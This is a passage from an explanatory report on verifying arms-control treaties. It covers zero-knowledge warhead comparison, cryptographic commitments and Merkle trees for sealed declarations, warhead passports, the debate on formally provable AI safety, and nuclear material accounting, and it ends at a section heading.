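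An *information barrier* is a set of electronics and procedures that takes such a measurement and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement. Specialists call the host's check *certification* and the inspector's check *authentication*. Certification in this sense is unrelated to the certificates discussed in this report.

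The two checks conflict because whoever has the device last before the inspection could tamper with it, and the host will not let the inspector open it once it has processed secret data. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) reports that in most projects the host ends up supplying the equipment. The inspector then has to rule out a hidden switch that turns the light green on command, and the host may also have supplied the tools for doing so.

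One proposal is to reverse the arrangement, so that the inspector supplies a single-use device. The host takes custody of it, measures the warheads in the inspector's presence and commits to the results without yet releasing them. The host may then take the device apart. Once satisfied that it worked as agreed, the host reveals the results. The danger is that the device might test for something other than what was agreed, for example by showing green only if a warhead holds more than a certain mass of plutonium.

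Both sides must also define which items get a green light. One option is a list of *attributes*, such as the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and a certain mix of *isotopes*, the variants of an element that differ in atomic mass. Russia, the United States and the IAEA chose these three for a joint project between 1996 and 2002. But if the threshold is published, a cheat knows how much plutonium a fake needs. The alternative is to compare each item with a *reference warhead* that both sides accept as genuine. Since no two manufactured objects are identical, the parties must still agree how large a difference to allow.

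*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes that a neural network analyse warhead measurements while they remain encrypted. Both sides would still have to trust the sensor, which takes the measurements before they are encrypted.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A physical version of a zero-knowledge proof can avoid recording the secret. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair,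 and Bob counts the totals. If each bag held 137 marbles and each bucket 5,218, Bob sees 5,355 twice and learns almost nothing about how many marbles each bag held.

In 2014 the same three researchers published a version for warheads in *Nature*. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. It has no electronics to rig, and the bubbles from successive exposures add up. Before the inspection, the host secretly *preloads* each detector with as many bubbles as the reference warhead will prevent from forming there.

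Suppose a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way. The reference warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300, so the right preload is 700. A fake lets through enough for 380.

| Object | Preload | Added in the inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference or genuine warhead | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fake with the genuine preload | 700 | 380 | 1,080 |
| Fake with a preload made to match it | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |
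| Reference with the fake's preload | 620 | 300 | 920 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector ends at about 1,000, as it would with no warhead. The random scatter also reveals nothing about the warhead. Bubble counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, and a preload made with neutrons has scatter of its own, so the total varies by about 32 whatever the split between preload and inspection. If the host could set the preload to exactly 700, the total would vary by only about 17, which would reveal that the inspection had added 300.

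The third row of the table shows how the host could cheat. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. With one reference and one fake, the detectors preloaded for the fake are paired with the reference half the time, and the resulting total of 920 reveals the fraud. After five rounds, the chance of catching it is about 97 per cent.

Testing many warheads together is more efficient. With one reference and 25 declared warheads, the host prepares 26 preloads and the inspector shuffles them. If the host includes one fake warhead and a preload made to match it, the fake escapes detection only if it receives that preload. The chance of that is one in 26, so the host is caught with a probability of 96 per cent. Replacing all 25 warheads with fakes is no riskier for the host, however. The host then supplies 25 fake preloads and one genuine one,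 and escapes if the genuine one goes to the reference, which is again a one in 26 chance. Any number of fakes in between is riskier for the host, and with two the chance of escape is one in 325.

These figures assume that the detectors always reveal a mismatch. If they miss one with probability β, the host's best chance of escape among n objects is about

$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\beta,$$

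which is 19 per cent for ten objects and β = 0.1. Repeating the test lowers it.

### The neutron experiment of 2016

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. They used seven detectors and about 1,191 bubbles per detector, summed over ten exposures. The p-value in the table is the probability that an object identical to the reference would show at least as large a difference by chance.

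| Object under the hood | p-value |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | at most $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 0.013 |

The agreed threshold determines whether the last fake passes. Rejecting p-values below 0.05 catches it but also rejects one genuine object in twenty. Rejecting only values below 0.01 lets it through. More bubbles would make fakes easier to distinguish from genuine objects. The experiment covered one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

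*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes computer simulations in which detectors picked up the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total in the model warhead. The test used high-energy neutrons, which are poor at telling isotopes apart, so a fake made of unsuitable plutonium might pass. Glaser and Goldston therefore simulated a second test with slower neutrons, which distinguished a ball with 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 from one with 81.2 per cent.

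The host's secrets are safe only if the measurement goes as planned. A panel at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that if the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would hold only the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. A slight misalignment would show up as edges in the image, and small errors could add up over many inspections. The host would therefore like to see the results first, but the inspector would then suspect a swap.

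One remedy is a physical commitment. Someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host examines the detectors in private and releases them if they show nothing secret. The inspector then develops the film to confirm that the detectors are unchanged.

The inspectors also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but a rejection exposes part of the preload. Philippe and colleagues offer a partial solution in which the inspector can choose some detectors after an inspection, have them cleared and test them again in the open beam. Pressure clears the detectors by turning the bubbles back into droplets.

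### The resonance method

In 2016, R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a method that is much more sensitive to isotopes. Atomic nuclei absorb X-rays strongly at a few precise energies, which differ from one isotope to another. A beam with a broad range of energies passes through the warhead, whose nuclei absorb part of the beam at the energies specific to their isotopes. The rest strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes. Nuclei in the foil absorb what remains at those energies and re-emit it toward detectors. A lead barrier shields the detectors from the warhead. A warhead with more uranium-235 therefore produces a weaker uranium-235 signal from the foil.

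The host keeps the foil's thickness secret so that the inspector cannot work back from the signal to the warhead. But a reference and a genuine warhead measured with the same foil should give the same signal. The two sides hold the foil jointly between measurements so that the host cannot change it. Danagoulian's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* outlines a scheme in which the host provides the foil and the candidate warheads, the inspectors provide the detectors and electronics, and the two sides hold the reference jointly.

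The first experiment used plates of depleted uranium, about 3 or 6 millimetres thick, between sheets of plastic that stood in for explosives. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, made fakes by replacing the uranium with lead of the same mass per unit area. If $T$ is the strength of the uranium signal and $\delta$ its uncertainty, the discrepancy between a candidate and the reference is

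$$\nu = \frac{T_{\text{candidate}} - T_{\text{reference}}}{\sqrt{\delta_{\text{candidate}}^2 + \delta_{\text{reference}}^2}}.$$

With only chance variation, a genuine object would score between −3 and 3 in 99.7 per cent of tests. The three fakes made entirely with lead scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and one with half its uranium replaced by lead scored 4.6. A repeat measurement of the genuine object on another day scored 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed slightly. An alarm set at 3 would have caught every fake, but one set at 5, which Vavrek and colleagues consider suitable if the priority is to avoid false accusations, would have missed the half-lead fake.

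Each measurement took about an hour, but real warheads are thicker, and uranium-235 and plutonium-239 give weaker useful signals. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about five million dollars would need 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for one uranium design and five hours for the hardest plutonium design. Measurements from several random angles are meant to catch fakes that have the right isotopes in the wrong shape, but the experiment did not test this.

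The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole signal. Each isotope produces several peaks, which might give the inspector enough equations to solve for the warhead's thickness. The host can counter this by placing plates of the same materials, in secret amounts, in front of the warhead. The inspector could then calculate only an upper limit on the thickness.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, have since shown experimentally that neutron resonances can serve the same purpose and respond to both isotopes and shape.

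### Where the reference warhead comes from

All these methods show only that objects match. The Sandia panel observed that all the items a host had ever declared could match one another and still be no different from an empty container. To conclude that the items are warheads, the inspector needs a reference known to be genuine, which comparison cannot supply.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random on an unannounced visit. The host relies on those missiles to deter attack, so it has a strong reason to arm them with working warheads. Marleau and colleagues note that an inspector might still fear that the host had planted a fake in advance, and they suggest comparing warheads from several missiles. If half of a large missile force carried fakes, five random picks would all be fakes only about 3 per cent of the time, and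 a mixture would fail the comparison. To improve those odds, the host would have to disarm most of its missiles.

This is a good argument, but it depends on what the host values as well as on physics. It also covers only the type of warhead on those missiles, so bombs in storage would need their own reference. The reference then has to reach the inspection site and stay under seal, possibly for years, because the inspector needs it for every later comparison. Vavrek and colleagues regard the reference's authenticity as an open question that nobody can fully settle without classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

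A certificate could include the bubble counts, the inspector's random choices and a proof that the results met the agreed threshold, but the reference's provenance would be an assumption.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a proof can establish outside a computer. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that the only way to control very powerful AI is to require mathematical proof that it is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides this approach into three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Examples in this literature include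 DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and sensors that detect tampering and erase their secret keys.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that every transistor worked. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

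Dickson also argues that many dangers are too complex to model and that the necessary data do not exist. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson did not expect AI to overcome these obstacles in time. AI systems have since become far better at finding proofs, but a proof about a particular body or canister still requires measurements of it.

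Defenders answered that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than they make. One reader pointed out that a synthesiser's maker would have to prove only that the machine cannot produce certain listed pathogens, not predict the effects of every possible DNA sequence. Martinez Suñe added that the 2024 framework does not require a zero failure rate, since a specification can limit the probability of harm. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* takes a similar position, calling for a ban on human-level AI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks that many papers promise too much.

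The defenders' answer works for narrow, conditional claims, which are the kind a treaty certificate would make. Dickson's objections do not apply to a proof that canister 12 is exempt *if* the scale was accurate to within 0.1 kilograms and the canister on it was number 12. Whether anyone can put a reliable probability on those conditions remains in dispute.

Inspectors can often estimate the probability of natural errors. They can test a scale with known weights, and bubble counts follow a known statistical law. The probability of sabotage is harder to estimate, because an opponent who knows the model will look for whatever it leaves out. The 1 per cent chance of a compromised scale was only an assumption, and no record of past inspections could establish it for a rival who has not yet tried to cheat. Choosing the scale at random solves part of this problem, because the one in ten chance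 of using the rigged scale comes from the inspector's own draw and does not depend on the host's plans.

A certificate based on measurements should list its physical assumptions. For some, such as the accuracy of the scale, it can give a probability and the test that supports it. For others, such as the history of a reference warhead before the inspectors first saw it, it can only name the people who vouch for them.

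## Sealed declarations that can be opened and checked in part

Inspectors can compare two warheads without learning the design of either, but they first need to know where the warheads are. A rival could use a list of those locations to choose targets. Cryptography lets a state hand over the list sealed, prove that the list satisfies certain rules, and open individual entries when inspectors are ready to visit.

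### Why states keep their lists secret

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Inspections must be likely enough to expose secret arming that they deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating requires at least a 60 per cent chance of detection, but inspections with more than a 40 per cent chance would expose enough bases to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection suits both states, although both would be better off without an arms race.

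By their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In the INF negotiations, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that rivals who expect deception do sometimes risk intensive verification during periods of domestic political uncertainty.

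One option is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complies. Coe and Vaynman doubt that rivals would trust it, because the monitor might favour one side, or one side might spy on it, as the United States reportedly did with UN inspectors in Iraq. Cryptography can do part of the monitor's job, since a proof can show that a hidden list obeys a rule without relying on an official who could be bribed or bugged. But the proof cannot replace a physical inspection, in which a human monitor could enter a building and count the warheads.

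### Sealing a single entry

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It has to be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the content from the outside, and *binding*, so that the owner cannot swap the content later. A state can make one with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It puts a random number r in front of its entry m and publishes

$$C = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. To open the commitment, the state reveals r and m, and the other side recomputes the hash.

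The random number r is necessary because treaty entries are easy to guess. If an entry names one of 100 sites, one of seven statuses and a number of warheads from 0 to 200, there are only 140,700 possibilities. Without r, a rival could hash them all on a laptop in about a second and see which one matches. With a random 256-bit r, it would have to try about $10^{77}$ values of r for each possible entry. The random number also gives identical entries different hashes, so a rival cannot tell from the hashes that two depots hold the same stock.

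To break the binding property, a state would need a *collision*, meaning two texts with the same hash. It could then publish the hash and later open whichever text suited it. For a good 256-bit function, finding a collision by trial takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need roughly ten trillion years.

### Opening one entry out of many

A state could hash its whole declaration at once, but it would then have to open all of it or none. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows partial openings. Suppose a state has 40 warheads at a depot, 12 at an airfield, 41 at a missile base and 3 at a workshop. It seals each entry with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs:

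$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}).$$

The state publishes only R, the *root*. To open the entry for the missile base, it reveals $m_3$, $r_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The checker computes $h_3$ from the entry $m_3$ and the random number $r_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with R. If the state had changed 41 to 31, every hash from $h_3$ up would differ, and the result would not match R. The rival learns nothing about the other three sites, because the random numbers used to compute $h_4$ and $h_{12}$ hide their entries.

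The method scales well. With a million entries, an opening needs 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes if each takes 32.

### Earlier proposals

Sealed military inventories were proposed before most of the cryptography now used for them existed. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, suggested that each side send the other a daily encrypted table from every battalion, listing its tanks and other equipment limited by the treaty. Inspectors would choose a battalion, and its government would give them the readable table and the key. The inspectors would encrypt the table with that key and compare the result with the file they already had. For 60,000 items on each side, the traffic would be about six megabytes a day.

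Garwin wanted each item to carry a numbered tag, because numbers make a partial count useful. If a battalion declares 200 tanks without numbers, inspectors can't detect a violation until they have found more than 200. With numbers, they can detect it by finding a single unlisted tank. If a tenth of the tanks were unlisted, the chance that 23 tanks found at random would all be listed is $0.9^{23}$, about 9 per cent.

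The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) applied the idea to warheads, with a sealed record for each one giving its serial number, type, date of assembly, status and location. States could add dummy records to hide the total number of warheads. Ten years earlier, the United States had proposed a confidential exchange of stockpile figures, and Russia had declined to discuss the draft. According to the report, states will not exchange data until they trust each other, but they cannot build trust without exchanging data. Sealed records would let the exchange begin early. They would also force each state to decide whether to lie before it knew which records its rival would ask to see.

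Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, also point out that old sealed records could later document a warhead's history. This would help inspectors who need to know where a reference warhead came from, though the records would show only what the state had recorded at the time.

### An escrow for North Korea

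Philippe, Glaser and Felten describe such a scheme for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Early in the talks, the United States had asked North Korea for a detailed list of its nuclear sites. Handing over the list would have given the United States targets to attack if the talks collapsed.

Their scheme lays a grid over the country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or somewhat under two kilometres. This gives 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points, and each has its own place at the bottom of a Merkle tree 18 levels deep. The procedure runs as follows:

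1. North Korea seals an entry for every point. The entry either describes a site or records that there is none. It publishes only the root, which would fit on a slip of paper.
2. It stops making weapons material and components, and agrees not to move weapons between sites. Satellites can watch for movements.
3. When the talks allow, it opens the outer layer of one site's entry, which gives the type of facility, coordinates and status. Before the visit it opens an inner layer with the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium.
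4. Inspectors compare the entry with what they find, and can tag the items. The two sides then go on to another site.
5. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that entry. If the entry describes a site, an inspection follows later. If it is empty, North Korea has to admit a special inspection.

Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

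Because the grid has entries for empty points, North Korea can prove that it declared nothing at a place without revealing anything about any other place. A sorted list of sites would be much shorter, since North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 to declare, but proving a gap in the list would reveal the two real sites on either side.

Confidence grows faster if inspectors choose the sites at random, though North Korea might insist on its own order. The challenges in step 5 need a limit, because every answer confirms or refutes an American guess. This would be harmless if the guesses were random, since only about one point in a thousand has a site, but intelligence agencies guess from evidence. North Korea could also abuse the procedure by sealing vague entries for hundreds of empty places. It could then answer a challenge to any suspicious building by saying that the building was declared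 and would be inspected in its turn. The parties could prevent this by capping the number of declared sites, if North Korea could prove, without opening the entries, that it had kept to the cap.

### Proving a rule about sealed figures

Zero-knowledge proofs make that possible. For example, the state can prove that the four sites with 40, 12, 41 and 3 warheads hold 96 in total without revealing any of the four numbers. It starts by splitting each number into a left part, picked at random, and a right part, chosen so that the last three digits of their sum give the number. It then seals all eight parts separately.

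| Site | Warheads (secret) | Left part | Right part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 40 | 713 | 327 |
| Airfield | 12 | 208 | 804 |
| Missile base | 41 | 950 | 091 |
| Workshop | 3 | 466 | 537 |
| Total, last three digits | 96 | 337 | 759 |

The state announces the column totals 337 and 759, which add up to 1,096, or 96 when only the last three digits are kept. The checker tosses a coin to decide whether the state opens all the left parts or all the right parts, then adds up the opened parts and compares the sum with the announced total. Each column on its own consists of random numbers, so the checker learns nothing about any single site.

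If the real total were 100, at least one of the announced column totals would be false, and the coin toss would expose it at least half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh splits reduce the risk of missing a false total to about one in a million, provided a further check confirms that every split uses the same stocks. A full scheme must also rule out negative stocks, since an entry of 997 would count as minus three.

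More elaborate systems turn the whole exchange into a single short message that anybody can check later. They can handle any rule that a program can test. For example, a state could prove that its sealed missile positions account for all the satellite sightings without revealing which missile matches which sighting.

### The warhead passport

The United States estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 nonstrategic warheads, which are meant for shorter-range weapons. These warheads have largely gone without formal verification. They are small and mobile, so a sealed list would soon be out of date. Perry and Zhukov (2025) therefore propose a "passport" for each warhead in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. The passport is a chain of sealed records, with a new record added whenever something happens to the warhead. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

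Each record gives the time, place, status, operation and people involved. It identifies one of the warhead's main components and two parts that wear out, a tritium bottle and a battery. Other fields are for declaring an exception and its reason. The fields form a small Merkle tree of their own, so the state can open one field without opening the rest. The last field is the root of the warhead's previous record, so changing an old record would break every later link.

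With each commitment the state sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new record follows lawfully from the previous one. The coded rules are invented, but Perry and Zhukov based them on unclassified documents and on conversations with retired US officials who had worked with the two countries' inventory systems. They include these:

| Country | Rule |
|---|---|
| United States | A transfer of custody must name two different people |
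| United States | After a change of custodian, the next record must be an inventory |
| United States | Transport to a missile at Minot or Malmstrom must take between 1 and 360 minutes |
| Russia | Depot-level maintenance may take place only at a central storage site |
| Russia | After a handover to a rail crew, the next record must be a rail shipment |
| Russia | Installing or exchanging a short-lived part must change the recorded bottle or battery |

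Neither government would rely on a hash function that the other had chosen. The passport therefore uses two, the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, with one result written after the other. A state that wanted to swap a record would need two texts that give the same result under both functions. The pairing does less for secrecy, because if either function leaked its input, the combined result would leak it too. Philippe, Glaser and Felten mention more complex combinations that keep each security property as long as one of the functions has it.

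### Challenges and exceptions

A rival sees a stream of commitments and cannot tell which belong to the same warhead. At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's records and asks to see certain fields. Suppose the United States takes a warhead out of service at its Pantex plant in Texas and does maintenance on it there, which produces two records. Russia later challenges the newer record and learns the place, the operation and the link to the older record. Because a warhead can change location only through a transport, Russia can infer that the older record's location is also Pantex.

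An opening can therefore reveal more than the fields it contains, and a large AI system would be good at making such inferences. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a similar warning about proposals to monitor AI training, where better analysis makes it easier to detect violations but also to discover unrelated secrets. The timing of records also reveals information, because states send them as events happen. A sudden burst could indicate an exercise or an alert, and a rival could compare the times with satellite pictures.

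Some lawful events break the coded rules. In Perry and Zhukov's example, Russia sends a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-na-Amure, and a rule requires the trip to take 72 to 80 hours. A blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot prove that the arrival record obeys the rule, so it marks the record as an exception and opens the field that explains why. The accompanying proof shows only that Russia has declared an exception. The United States can accept the explanation, perhaps after checking weather data, or take the matter to a joint commission. The parties would have to watch how often each side declared exceptions.

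The published design also has two gaps. First, none of its rules adds up a stockpile, so it could show that every warhead moved lawfully even if the total exceeded a limit. A proof like the one for the four sites could close that gap. Second, Perry and Zhukov do not describe a check that the previous record behind a hidden link was ever sent, or that no other record already follows it. Two warheads could therefore share one history unnoticed until challenges opened the links of both. Private digital currencies prevent the same problem, spending a hidden coin twice, by publishing a one-time tag whenever a coin is spent. The passport could use such tags too.

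### What the proofs cost

Perry and Zhukov ran 92 test cases for the Russian rules and 59 for the American ones on a rented machine with 64 GB of memory. The averages were almost the same:

| | Russian rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 4 min 24 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Making the proof | 32 min 49 s | 32 min 50 s |
| Checking the proof | 23.18 ms | 22.69 ms |
| Size of the proof | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |

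They estimate computing and storage needs for a very busy treaty with 10,000 records a day. At that rate the states would need about 260 such machines to make the proofs, but one machine could check a day's proofs in about four minutes. Commitments and opened fields would fill roughly 22 GB in thirty years. Perry and Zhukov suggest discarding each proof after checking it, since its maker could produce it again. Keeping the proofs for later rechecks would take only another 42 GB.

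The two hash functions account for much of the computation. The program turns each set of rules into more than 23 million equations. Proving that one field belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 equations with SHA-256 but 4,050 with Poseidon, a function designed for such proofs. But Poseidon is much newer, and both governments would have to be persuaded to trust a function that neither had chosen.

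### Secret parameters and ageing cryptography

The passport uses a proof system called Groth16, which needs a one-time setup. Whoever runs the setup draws secret random numbers, computes public parameters from them and should then destroy the secrets. Anyone who kept them could forge a proof of any false claim. The usual remedy is for several parties to contribute a secret each, so that forgery is possible only if all of them keep or share theirs. This suits two rivals, because the United States can rule out Russian forgeries by destroying its own secret. But Groth16 needs a new setup whenever the coded rules change, so every amendment to the treaty's rules would require one.

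Groth16 relies on *pairings*, a type of calculation with elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could work out the setup's secrets from the public parameters and forge proofs. Proofs that the other side had received and dated before such machines existed could still be trusted. A properly made proof would also still reveal nothing about the hidden data, even to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Proof systems built only on hash functions need no secret setup, and cryptographers expect them to withstand quantum computers. Their proofs are much larger, often around 100 kilobytes, but 10,000 a day would total only one gigabyte.

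Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2005 the National Research Council gave SHA-1 as its example of a secure one, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, as cryptographers had long expected. Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest that states renew their commitments with additional hash functions when doubts arise. Renewal preserves binding if it comes early enough, but it cannot restore secrecy, because the rival still has the old commitments and can attack them for as long as the data matter. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) notes the same concern about ordinary encrypted data, some of which could still do damage if decrypted ten years from now.

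Secrecy also depends on how a state manages its keys. In the passport, each state derives all its random numbers from one long-term key so that it doesn't have to store them. A thief who obtained the key could test guesses about decades of records. Records with an opened field would be the easiest targets, because the opening includes the hash of a neighbouring field. Changing the key every year would limit how many records one stolen key exposes.

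AI systems have made the lifetime of cryptography harder to predict. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, so treaty designers cannot tell whether pairing-based cryptography is among them. They said that the new post-quantum standards, which the US government has adopted to protect against quantum computers, are unaffected. They also said that they had promptly told the US government and would not publish their methods, so a Russian negotiator would have to assume that the United States knows of weaknesses that Russia does not.

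Replacement schemes can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In November, an internal Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group judged the attack currently far too slow to break those standards, but expected it to improve. The group recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which each scheme can be replaced quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise concludes that the ability to switch algorithms matters more than trust in any one of them.

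A treaty would therefore list the hash functions and proof systems in a technical annex that a joint commission can change without the treaty being ratified again. The parties could also require two proofs with each record, based on different mathematics, and accept the record only if both pass. A forger would then have to break both systems. But as with the paired hash functions, the data would be harder to keep secret, because a flaw in either proof could expose it.

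### False records under a valid seal

A state can seal a false declaration. The passport takes its data from existing inventory systems, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia, and depends on those systems being accurate. Perry and Zhukov argue that a state with wrong records could lose track of a weapon, and that foreign satellites or intercepted messages might expose a discrepancy.

These are good reasons for a state to keep accurate records for its own use, but they do not guarantee that the treaty software reads the same records. Perry and Zhukov expect a fake second database to be costly to maintain, but a state hiding fifty warheads would hardly need one. It could leave them out of the data it passes on. The fifty would have no passports and send no records, and every proof about the others would still be valid.

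Honest records can also be wrong. In August 2007 a US bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot to Louisiana because crews had mistaken them for unarmed ones, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half. A passport system would not have recorded the move until then, so its last sealed records would still have placed the warheads at Minot.

Inspectors therefore have to open some entries and compare them with actual warheads, using serial numbers or the physical measurements that don't reveal a warhead's design. If they visit a declared site and find a warhead that is not on the list, the state cannot claim that it had declared the warhead, because it cannot add an entry to a root it published years before. These checks do not reveal undeclared warheads kept elsewhere.

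## Nuclear material accounts as a checkable ledger

Inspectors can count warheads, but much of the world's plutonium and uranium is liquid, powder or gas inside a working plant, where people can only measure it. States under IAEA safeguards keep accounts of this material, which the agency audits. A small program could do much of the auditing, but it could not make the measurements more accurate.

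### The material balance

The books divide a plant into one or more *material balance areas*. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines these as areas where it is possible to determine every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the whole stock inside. The operator records each transfer as an *inventory change*, with a code such as RD for a delivery from elsewhere in the country or SF for an export. Usually once a year, the operator takes a *physical inventory*, which means measuring everything on hand. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the stock expected from the books minus the stock measured:

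$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

"Receipts" here covers every increase and "shipments" every decrease, including waste and radioactive decay. Here are the accounts of an invented *reprocessing plant*, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 |
| Receipts | 8,000 |
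| Shipments, including waste | 7,930 |
| Closing stock | 420 |
| MUF | 50 |

In a reactor or a fuel store, the material stays inside items that inspectors can count, so MUF should be zero. Any other value indicates a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item. A plant that handles loose material almost never gets zero, because every entry has a measurement error. MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material. An audit published in February 2005 gave a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kilograms at Sellafield in Britain, and the operator insisted that the figure did not mean material had left the site.

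### What a program can check exactly

Most bookkeeping rules make good predicates, but nearly every entry also depends on a measurement.

| Entry | What a program can confirm | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | It equals the previous closing stock | Nothing new |
| Receipt | The sender recorded a shipment with the same batch number | The amount that arrived |
| Waste | The discarded batches add up to the total | The plutonium left in the waste |
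| Decay | The loss follows from the dates and the mix of isotopes | The mix of isotopes |
| Closing stock | The items add up, and no batch number appears twice | The contents of each item |

Even the arithmetic needs agreed rules. The IAEA requires operators to add up the items in a batch before rounding to the nearest gram. Three items of 10.4 grams therefore count as 31 grams, although rounding each one first would give 30.

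If the shipper reports 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, a program that matches their records can confirm that both refer to the same drum and that the *shipper/receiver difference* is 5 kilograms, but it cannot determine which figure is right.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan had a much larger difference. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that by January 2003 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the estimated amount it had received since 1977. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to decay and 12 to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, which left 59 unexplained. A program can confirm that these four numbers add up to 206. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known the amounts in the tubes and the waste so precisely.

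### How large a loss stands out

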